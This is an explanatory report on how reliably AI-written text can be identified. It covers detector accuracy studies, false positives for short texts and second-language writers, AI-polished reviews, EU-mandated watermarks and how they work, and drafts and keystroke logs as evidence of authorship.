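Knowing a subject doesn't make a person good at spotting AI text, as Akpinar and colleagues found when they asked readers to guess which abstracts involved an LLM. People who often use LLMs for their own writing do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found them highly accurate without any training. These readers noticed stock vocabulary and sentence patterns, as well as tone and a lack of originality. One recognised a conclusion written by GPT-4o from phrases like "beacon of hope". Newer models favour other words, so a reader probably needs recent practice.

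### What the newest tests found

Early detectors were inaccurate enough to justify their bad reputation. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reports that none of the 14 tools in a 2023 test reached 80% accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Detectors have done much better in recent tests. Desai and colleagues collected 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted to classify the texts, flagged one. Each caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. One of the 12 authors works for Pangram Labs, but researchers without that connection have reported similar results. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently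 Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on peer reviews. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) includes a small check in which both products correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 by recent LLMs. Even with no errors in 200 human texts, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

The least encouraging results come from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Nakajima and Mizuno took abstracts published before ChatGPT's release and had 23 LLM versions reduce each one to its key points and write a new abstract from them. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of these rewrites, depending on the LLM version.

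| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 96.7% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 97.3% |
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram 3.0 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | 1% | 95.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 100% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 20.2% to 93.5% |

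The last row differs from the others partly because the rewrites kept a person's ideas, while AI had supplied both ideas and prose in the other tests. Results within that row also vary widely depending on which LLM the writer used. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on rewrites by a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites for 18 of 20 versions. They caught only 26.6% and 3.8% for the other two, whose vocabulary differed most from that of the company's earlier models. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the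 newest version's rewrites. A school or journal should therefore ask which LLMs its detector's accuracy figure covers.

Results also vary by product. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors, with Pangram first and GPTZero second. Originality.ai, which Wolfrath and colleagues used on medical articles, also wrongly flagged more human text. Institutions can raise the false positive rate by choosing a looser standard. For GPTZero on university admissions essays, the rate was very low when only the label "AI" counted and about ten times as high when "mixed" and low-confidence results counted too (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026)).

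An AI detector also can't show whether the person who signed a declaration wrote the text, since a human ghostwriter's essay should pass. LLMs can sometimes name the writer. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. But the model needs to have been trained on a lot of the person's writing. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of 91 stories by people it said it did not know. A lecturer therefore can't use this method to check an ordinary student's essay, though it threatens the anonymity of well-published reviewers.

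### Short texts

Short texts are harder for a detector to classify. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) explains why this is so for detectors that average a score over all the words. An average over a few words varies more than an average over many, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. Suppose a detector's threshold wrongly flags 1% of human passages of 200 tokens. At 50 tokens, the scores of human passages spread out twice as far, so the same threshold wrongly flags about 12% of them if the typical human score stays the same.

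A detector's typical score for human text can change with the length of the passage. Janga and Zhan tested three free detectors, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages. On ten-token passages, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the human texts, while a simpler detector flagged 1% because it rates short human passages as less predictable.

Setting a separate threshold for each passage length prevents excess false accusations, but detectors still miss AI text. With a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 10.5% of ten-token passages. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should give no verdict when a passage is too short. They did not test commercial products, which probably do better.

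*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports a similar problem in Kazakh, where one classifier flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts as AI-written. Training it on shorter passages halved that rate. Adjusting its thresholds for text length then lowered the rate to 1.3%, and the classifier still caught 67.3% of 50-word AI passages.

### Writers in a second language

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written (Santiago Schnell, *Who Wrote This?*). All seven flagged the same 18 essays, which were significantly more predictable than the rest. But the detectors were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025).

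Free detectors still vary widely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company, which employs one of the three researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on simple word probabilities flagged almost every manuscript.

Park and colleagues then compared each manuscript with the version that a professional human editor had corrected. The company forbade its editors to rewrite anything with AI. After editing, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. No AI had written either version, so both detectors were responding to style. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but a detector that rarely flags any text would do the same. In Saha and colleagues' harder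 tests, with its threshold set to flag no human reviews in a trial set, Binoculars caught only about 22% of the fully AI-written reviews.

How predictable second-language writing looks also depends on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native writers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers.

The best commercial detector seems to have largely stopped mistaking second-language writers' own text for AI output. Desai and colleagues' human texts included 657 essays by learners of English, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the English texts in their trusted set. But second-language writers still face a greater risk that a detector will mistake text they polished with AI for generated text. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative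 AI in manuscripts for cancer journals. If the others mostly use it to correct their English, they are the people most likely to have such polished text.

### The theoretical limit

How well any detector can work depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. If a person and an LLM could both have produced a given essay, the essay alone can't prove which of them did. The total variation distance (TV) measures the difference between two sources, from 0 if both produce every text with the same probability to 1 if no text could come from both.

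Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to limit a common measure of detector quality, the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A related limit matters more to someone facing an accusation. The share of AI texts that a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. At a false positive rate of 1% and a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

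More text from the same source makes detection easier. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, so the TV for a single toss is 0.2. Someone guessing which coin they have will be right 60% of the time after one toss and about 98% of the time after 100. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same reasoning applies to texts. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, the TV for a collection of independent texts approaches 1 as the collection grows. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV of a single text quadruples it. A longer text helps for the same reason if it continues to show the same differences.

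Testing many texts together works well for a social media account that posts hundreds of messages, all from one person or one bot. It works less well for a student who wrote nine essays and had ChatGPT write the tenth, because the other nine come from a different source.

Today's AI text may still be detectable despite this limit, because the limit depends on TV, which may be large for real writing. Nobody can measure TV directly, but test results give a lower bound. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of the fully AI-written texts in Desai and colleagues' collection and flagged 0.01% of the human ones. Since the catch rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, TV for those texts must be at least about 0.97, which puts the AUROC limit above 0.999.

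Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as LLMs got better at imitating people. In their experiments with versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrank as the models grew. But current LLMs write more fluently and still have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

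Detection is also difficult because people write differently. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that a university's detector has to avoid accusing any honest student, including those whose natural style is closest to an LLM's. A threshold lenient enough for them will let more AI text through, however distinctive AI text is on average.

### What a flag is worth

A detector might report that an essay is "98% AI-generated". Schnell explains that this number may be a share of sentences, a similarity score or something else, and is not necessarily the chance that AI wrote the essay. To work out that chance, a teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of all the essays in the pool that AI wrote:

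share of flags that are right = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose 10,000 people declare that they used no AI, and a detector checks all their texts. The table gives two cases, one with many false declarations and a good detector, and one with few false declarations and a poor detector.

| | Good detector, 30% of declarations false | Poor detector, 5% of declarations false |
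|---|---|---|
| False declarations | 3,000 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| False declarations flagged | 2,400 | 100 |
| Honest declarations | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Honest declarations flagged | 35 | 190 |
| Flags that are right | 2,400 of 2,435 (99%) | 100 of 290 (34%) |

Both the base rate and the detector changed between these cases. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) shows the effect of the base rate alone, using a hypothetical conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations with a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of authors broke the rule, the detector flags 800 of them and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% did, it flags 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones. The AUROC is the same either way, so a conference cannot tell from a high AUROC how many of the people it accuses will be innocent.

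With Pangram 4.1's results on wholly human and wholly AI text, base rates matter much less. Even if only 5% of 10,000 declarations were false, the detector would flag about 480 of those 500, and probably no more than a few of the honest ones. But this assumes that everyone who lied had AI write the whole text and everyone else used no AI. Many real declarations cover texts that fall between these extremes.

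Passing a good detector is weaker evidence that a declaration is true than being flagged is that it is false. The good detector in the table missed 600 false declarations, and people who try to evade detection often succeed. Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### AI-polished text

Saha and colleagues studied the hardest case, AI-polished text. They started with 3,499 peer reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had several LLMs produce other versions. Some LLMs wrote a new review from the paper alone, some expanded key points from the human review, and some only polished the human review. Saha and colleagues then tested five detectors on the final collection of 50,156 reviews.

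Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI". At the many conferences that allow polishing but not generation, those labels would be false accusations. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%, depending on which LLM had polished the reviews. The free detectors either flagged more of the polished reviews or missed most of the generated ones. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their reviews and the conference had acted on each flag, a 3% rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

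Banning polishing as well would reduce false accusations but would be hard to enforce. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human", so it would miss most violations. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "human", but it also labelled 1% of the unaided reviews "AI".

Other researchers found that detectors flag polished text much more often. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of scientific abstracts that an LLM had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. This study tested abstracts rather than reviews, and its prompts and scoring also differed. An honest author who asks an LLM to tidy an abstract therefore can't predict how a detector will classify the result.

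Better software would not fully solve the problem, because the rule concerns who formed the opinions in a review, while the text mostly shows who chose the words. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia observe that reviews can read alike whether an LLM corrected them, expanded them from the reviewer's notes or wrote them entirely.

Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes added new points to a review when asked only to polish it, especially if the prompt included the paper or didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content. Pangram classed more of these reviews as AI-generated. Reviewers who want to follow a rule that allows only polishing can catch such additions by comparing the polished version with their draft.

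Asking an LLM to judge ideas separately from prose does not solve the problem. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly credited a person with the ideas in about 98% of texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. About 2% of such writers would therefore be wrongly accused, close to the rate that Saha and colleagues considered unacceptable. Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong about only two of 294 such texts, but this sample is too small to justify punishing anyone. Opus 5.5 also recognised only 64% of the 50 stories in which a person had put an AI's ideas into their own words, so a student who takes an argument from ChatGPT and writes it up unaided would often go undetected.

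Longer documents make the rule somewhat easier to enforce. The position paper track at NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions in 2026, 18.4% of the total, after Pangram flagged a large part of each one. NeurIPS also considered authors' declarations of AI use and patterns in their submissions. Pangram splits a long paper into passages and judges each one separately. If it wrongly flagged 3% of polished passages and the errors were independent, the chance of it flagging ten or more in a paper with 20 such passages would be about one in ten billion. Saha and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that the errors may not be independent, since one author's style runs through the whole paper.

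### Why estimates for a group can still be sound

A detector that is often wrong about individuals can still give a good estimate for a group, because its errors are predictable on average. If its error rates are known, then

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

In the second case in the table above, the poor detector flagged 290 of 10,000 declarations, or 2.9%, and about two thirds of those flags were wrong. The formula gives an estimate of (2.9 − 2) ÷ (20 − 2) = 5%, which chance would move between about 3% and 7%. A university could therefore estimate that roughly 500 of its students had made false declarations, but it could not tell which ones.

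This estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the false positive rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same 290 flags would imply that only 2.3% of the declarations were false. Researchers can measure false positives on text written before ChatGPT. On the cancer journals' manuscripts from that period, Pangram's false positive rate was far too low to account for much of the rise that Evanko and Di Natale found by 2024.

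Catch rates are harder to estimate, because nobody knows which LLMs a group of writers used or how. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the catch rate was more than four times as high for some LLM versions as for others, so the same share of flagged texts could imply very different amounts of AI use. Visokay and colleagues dealt with this partly by combining two detectors with different weaknesses. Binoculars and an open version of Pangram each caught about 72% of fully AI-generated benchmark texts, but Pangram caught 94% of texts written jointly by a person and an LLM, while Binoculars caught only 34%.

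Even a good estimate for a group of texts can mislead if its label is wrong. Pangram Labs announced that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this overstates the problem, because Pangram gave the label "AI" to more than 90% of the reviews that an LLM had expanded from a person's own points. The 21% is probably a reasonable estimate of how many reviews an LLM largely worded, but it doesn't measure how many reviewers let an LLM form their opinion of the paper.

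## Can watermarks or records of the writing process back up a declaration?

A watermark can sometimes disprove the statement "I used no AI", but no watermark test can prove it. Drafts, version histories and other records can support an honest writer's account, though they show how the words reached the page, not where the ideas came from. Watermarks have mattered more since August 2026, when European law began to require AI companies to mark the text their systems produce.

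A watermark is a pattern that an AI company deliberately puts into its model's word choices and can test for with a secret key. Ordinary detectors instead look for patterns that LLM writing happens to have.

### What changed in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to ensure, as far as is technically feasible, that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty does not apply to people who use these tools, or to systems that only help with standard editing. A separate rule requires publishers to label some AI-written text, unless someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

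Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't say how to mark text, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does. Independent experts chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann drafted it. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the law. The European Commission listed 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of them under the part for AI providers. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. This is the only mark the Code requires in plain text, because there is no file to carry a label.

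Google built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024. Users who rated about 20 million responses noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

Anthropic said on 14 August 2026 that its new Claude models would use a version of Google's method. The company marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one region (Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026)). By early December, 19 Claude models supported the mark, including several released before the law applied.

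OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October it announced a method called textGrain and said it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can turn the mark on, but it is off by default. Under this plan, ChatGPT users outside the EU, such as a student in London or a lawyer in Ottawa, still get unmarked text.

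### Who can run the tests

Most people can't test plain text for a watermark themselves. The Code lets companies restrict these tests to verified experts until more reliable ones exist, because the results can mislead. It requires companies to give free access to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, among others. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organisations of these kinds and for some businesses. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and does not reveal the user, the prompts or the conversation.

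So a university can probably get access, but a student it accuses can't run the same test on her own essay. The Code's list doesn't include courts or academic journals, but it is open-ended enough that either might qualify.

### How a secret key leaves a pattern

An LLM writes one token at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" may be about equally good. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a short passage about the weather with seven such choices, which allow 128 versions (2⁷) that all mean much the same. A watermark determines which of these versions the model writes.

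The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one way to do this in 2022, and Anthropic places its own method in the same family. In Aaronson's scheme, a function combines the secret key, the last few words and one candidate word, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. Anyone with the key can calculate exactly the same ones again. The function produces an r for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the largest value of

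r^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave that candidate. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the model writes "grey". With different preceding words, both numbers would change and "overcast" might win.

The exponent keeps the model's probabilities intact. A candidate with probability p has a value below x with probability x^p. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all their values are below x is x^(1−p). The probability density for this candidate having the value x and all the others falling below it is p·x^(p−1) × x^(1−p) = p. This is the same for every x between 0 and 1, so adding it up over that range gives p. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen as often as it would be without a watermark,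 so readers can't see the pattern.

To test a text, someone with the key recalculates r for every word that actually appears and adds up

−ln(1 − r)

over the whole text. If the text is unmarked, the r values are just random numbers, and each word adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An unmarked text of 200 words scores about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

Now suppose the model wrote the text, choosing between two equally likely words each time and always taking the one with the larger r. The larger of two random numbers tends to be high, so each word adds 1.5 to the score on average. The text scores about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

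A tester who accepts a 1% false positive rate would flag any 200-word text that scores above about 234. The table shows the average score for texts with different histories.

| How the 200 words came about | Average score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| A person chose all of them | 200 | Rarely |
| A person chose 190 and AI chose 10 | 205 | Rarely |
| A person chose 130 and AI chose 70 | 235 | About half the time |
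| AI chose all of them | 300 | Nearly always |

With ten AI-chosen words, the score rises by only 5, about a third of a standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish from chance variation. Smaller shares of AI-chosen words can be detected in longer texts because, for a given share, the signal grows in proportion to the length and the noise only with its square root. In a 1,000-word essay, AI would need to have chosen about 150 words, or 15% of the text instead of 35%, for an even chance of detection.

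Real text offers far fewer free choices than this example. If the model gives the next word a 99% probability, that word adds only about 0.05 to the average score, a tenth of what an even choice adds. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". For the same reason, marks are weak in mathematics, computer code and factual prose. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but in far fewer passages of mathematics.

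### How the companies' methods differ

A drawback of Aaronson's scheme is that the key and the preceding words determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer.

SynthID-Text reduces this problem by holding a tournament. The model draws several candidate words at random, according to their probabilities, and the key gives each one a 0 or a 1 for every round. In each round, candidates compete in pairs. The one with the 1 advances, and ties are broken at random. The tester averages the 0s and 1s of the words in the text, and an average clearly above one half indicates a watermark. Suppose two words are equally likely. Half the time, both candidates in a pair are the same word, and the winner has a 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. The average after one round is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and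 further rounds add more evidence. Because the candidates are still drawn at random, the key does not fully determine the word.

OpenAI's textGrain sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's freedom to choose words the watermark may use up. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, explained this in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, but with any one key the model favors one word and can still choose either. Entropy, the usual measure of this freedom, falls from 1 bit to 0.88. Aaronson's scheme would use up the whole bit and leave a stronger signal.

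Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, described its own method on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* uses a mathematically equivalent form of Aaronson's selection rule, with several secret keys so that answers still vary. It reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate OpenAI used. The two companies tested different texts, so their results don't show which method is better.

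### What a watermark says about a declaration

A watermark can contradict the claim "I used no AI". It is in some ways fairer evidence than an ordinary detector's result, because false alarms depend on a random key and not on how a person writes. A second-language writer with a plain, predictable style is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else. ICML's hidden phrases had the same advantage, and the organisers could make the odds of a false match far smaller.

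The false positive rate still matters. At 1%, the test would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 honest declarations, far more than Pangram probably would. Checking for five companies' watermarks with independent tests at 1% each would wrongly flag 4.9% of honest texts (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 490 in 10,000. A university can largely avoid the problem by requiring a much higher score before it acts. This works for long essays but often not for short answers.

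Even a genuine mark shows only that the company's AI processed the text. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude "heavily edited". It is therefore almost impossible to use a mark to contradict a declaration that admits to AI editing, because an honest signer would expect the text to carry one.

Writers also can't easily predict whether AI editing will leave a detectable mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up a press release could stamp it with an AI signature. Anthropic replies that a proofread text is mostly the person's own words, so the mark may have too little to attach to. Either can happen, depending on how many words the model chooses. Suppose two students use ChatGPT, with its mark turned on, for what both might call polishing a 1,000-word essay. If ChatGPT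 freely chose 50 of the words, the score would rise by about 25, less than the standard deviation of 32. If it freely chose 300, the score would rise by 150, and the test would almost certainly flag the essay.

Translation leaves the clearest watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a scientist wrote a paper in Portuguese and had Claude translate it into English, the whole text would be watermarked even though all the ideas were hers. If she had declared the translation and kept the original, she would have a good answer to anyone who questioned her authorship.

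### What a missing watermark says

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a declaration of no AI use is true if the test misses most false declarations. Suppose 30% of these declarations are false, and the test has a 1% false positive rate. If it catches 95% of the false ones, only about 2% of the declarations that pass are false. But if it catches 17%, about 26% of those that pass are false, so the university has learned very little from the test.

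The 17% comes from OpenAI's own test on edited text. Replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Small edits have a large effect because changing one word also changes the r values of the words after it. If r depends on the four preceding words, as Raschka describes for Claude, a word keeps its mark only if neither it nor any of those four words is replaced. Replacing 10% of the words at random therefore leaves 59% of the marks (0.9⁵), and replacing 25% leaves 24%. OpenAI may use a different number of preceding words, but the effect would be similar.

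A watermark is much harder to edit out of a dissertation than out of a paragraph. If every word offered an even choice, a 3,000-word essay with a quarter of its words replaced would still score more than six standard deviations above an unmarked one. Real essays offer fewer free choices, so their scores would be lower. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but replacing every word will, and that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated.

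Much AI text never had a watermark, including the essays and papers that people wrote with ChatGPT in 2023. For six earlier Claude models, the watermark may also be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how readily the model chooses less likely words.

Open-weight models are the largest gap. Companies add the watermark in the software that picks each word, so anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two Chinese companies that make leading open-weight models, was among the signatories in November. Christ, Gunn and colleagues have proposed putting the pattern into the model's parameters instead, so that everything it writes is marked. They prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove it, but open-weight models that people have already downloaded don't have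 it.

A tester also has to know which watermark to look for. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *ByteMark* that even if every company used the same method, their marks would be incompatible, because each company's models split text into tokens differently. One model they examined treats "watermark" as a single token, and another splits it into "wat", "erm" and "ark". A tester who splits the text the wrong way calculates the wrong r values and loses most of the signal. Wang and Li propose a pattern based on the bytes of the published text, which are the same whichever model wrote it, so one detector and one shared key would cover every company that took part.

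The Code takes a looser approach. By 2 February 2027, signatories must let a user send a text to the right company's test, add a public sign that identifies which test to use, join a shared detector, or offer something comparable. This should make checking easier, but it won't cover companies that add no watermark.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* acknowledges that text watermarking is an early technology "with significant limitations". Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, notes that the watermark test cannot show how much a person contributed, who created the text or whether it is accurate. Li told 樊 that a mark is a lead for further checking. For a university, that means asking the student for other evidence, such as drafts.

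### Drafts, version histories and keystroke logs

A writing record is evidence of how a text was written. Unlike a watermark, it is normally held by the writer, and it can support a declaration as well as undermine one. The missing drafts in *Godwin v Godwin*, for example, might have cleared the two witnesses.

Many writers already have a record of their writing process, because Google Docs saves earlier versions automatically, as does Microsoft Word when a document is stored online. If the history shows an argument developing over three evenings, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, a chatbot is less likely to have supplied the essay in one go. A 900-word block that appears all at once is harder to interpret, because the student might have pasted it from ChatGPT or from their own notes in another program.

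Keystroke logs record each key press and its timing. Companies such as Grammarly and GPTZero turn similar data into authorship reports, which can show how much of a document the writer typed, how much they pasted, and how long they worked on it. A lecturer can read such a report in a minute. Spending ten minutes replaying the writing of each essay would take 33 hours for 200 essays, half as long as giving every student a 20-minute oral exam.

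There is less evidence about how reliable these records are than there is for detectors. Researchers who study keystrokes typically ask volunteers to compose one text and copy out another, and software can often tell the two apart because people pause longer and revise more when composing. But a student doing coursework may mix the two in one afternoon, typing up handwritten notes, copying long quotations, pasting in an old draft and then composing the conclusion from scratch. A company that sells authorship reports should therefore be able to say how often its software misjudges honest students on real assignments, not only volunteers in an experiment. People can also fake writing records, so a convincing one is good evidence but not proof.

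A record of typing also doesn't show who came up with the ideas, which is what matters most to many examiners. If one student gets an argument from ChatGPT and another thinks of it unaided, their version histories may look the same. A saved conversation with the chatbot fills some of this gap by showing what the person asked for and what they accepted, so it supports a disclosure better than anything in the finished text. But as with ICLR's rule for reviewers, only people who admit to using AI will hand one over.

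AI companies could also store everything their models write and compare a suspicious essay with those records. This would work even for short or factual passages that can't carry a watermark. The Code makes such logging optional and does not accept it as a substitute for a watermark. Companies that do it must store only the output, give users control over what is kept and for how long, and delete it securely afterwards. The Code also says it creates no general duty to keep prompts. These limits protect privacy, but they also mean a university can't count on a company having a copy.

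### What records cost honest writers

A full writing record shows what the writer deleted, when they worked and how often they stopped. Their typing rhythm can also help identify them. A journalist's early draft may name a source whom the published version protects, and a lawyer's may contain a client's secrets. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a confidentiality objection to a short AI certificate failed, but the same objection would be much stronger against a demand for every draft.

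The burden also falls unevenly, because a student who writes by hand, dictates because of a disability, or works offline on an old laptop may have a record that looks suspicious or no record at all. Requiring everyone to write in one approved program would solve this for the university, but it would put students under observation for weeks, compared with three hours in an exam hall.

Asking for records only when there is another reason for doubt is less intrusive. A university could tell students at the start of a course to keep their drafts and leave version history on, and ask to see them only if a watermark test, a detector or a weak oral exam raises a question. The records would stay on students' own computers unless they needed them. This works only if the university treats a missing record as a gap in the evidence, not as an admission. As more honest students produce their drafts when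 asked, a student without any will seem more suspicious, even if sharing drafts is officially voluntary.

### Signing the record

Cryptography can make some records harder to dispute. The Code requires companies to add digitally signed and time-stamped metadata to AI-generated content in formats that support it, including PDFs and Word documents. The metadata says whether the content is AI-generated, and the signature shows whether anyone has altered it. The Code also encourages companies to record what kind of edits an AI system made, which would provide a small record of the writing process. But the metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies the text into a new document.

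Writers can use a similar method to prove that a draft existed on a certain date. A hash function turns the file into a short string of characters, which changes completely if even a comma in the file changes. The writer sends the string to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date. If someone later questions the draft, the writer can share the file, and anyone can recalculate the string and check that it matches. The service never sees the text, so the writer gives up almost no privacy. The time stamp doesn't show how the draft was written, but a date before ChatGPT's release would be nearly conclusive evidence that AI didn't write it, as the date of an edit can be on Wikipedia.

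More ambitious proposals would have the keyboard or the writing program digitally sign the typing as it happens. At best, this would prove that somebody pressed the keys. It would need special software or hardware on every writer's computer, and a student without it would have no signed record to support a declaration.

The Code also requires companies to let users download a signed copy of a test result, with a hash of the text, a link to the test and the time. A university could put this certificate in a student's file, so that nobody could later dispute which version of the essay it had tested. Even a genuine certificate reporting no watermark would show only that one company's test had found none in that text.

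## Is it enough that someone answers for the text, whoever wrote it?

Having someone answer for the text is enough for most writing meant to inform people, as long as that person has checked it and has something to lose if it is wrong. It isn't enough when the value of a text depends on who produced it, as with an exam essay, a witness statement or a book sold as human-written.

### The case for asking only who is responsible

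Suppose a hospital publishes a leaflet with the wrong dose of a painkiller. The mistake is equally dangerous whether a pharmacist or a chatbot made it, and a colleague can find it by checking the leaflet against the prescribing guidelines without knowing who wrote it. A signed statement that a person wrote the leaflet would not have protected patients, but requiring a named pharmacist to sign that she had checked the doses might have, because it would have given her a reason to check them.

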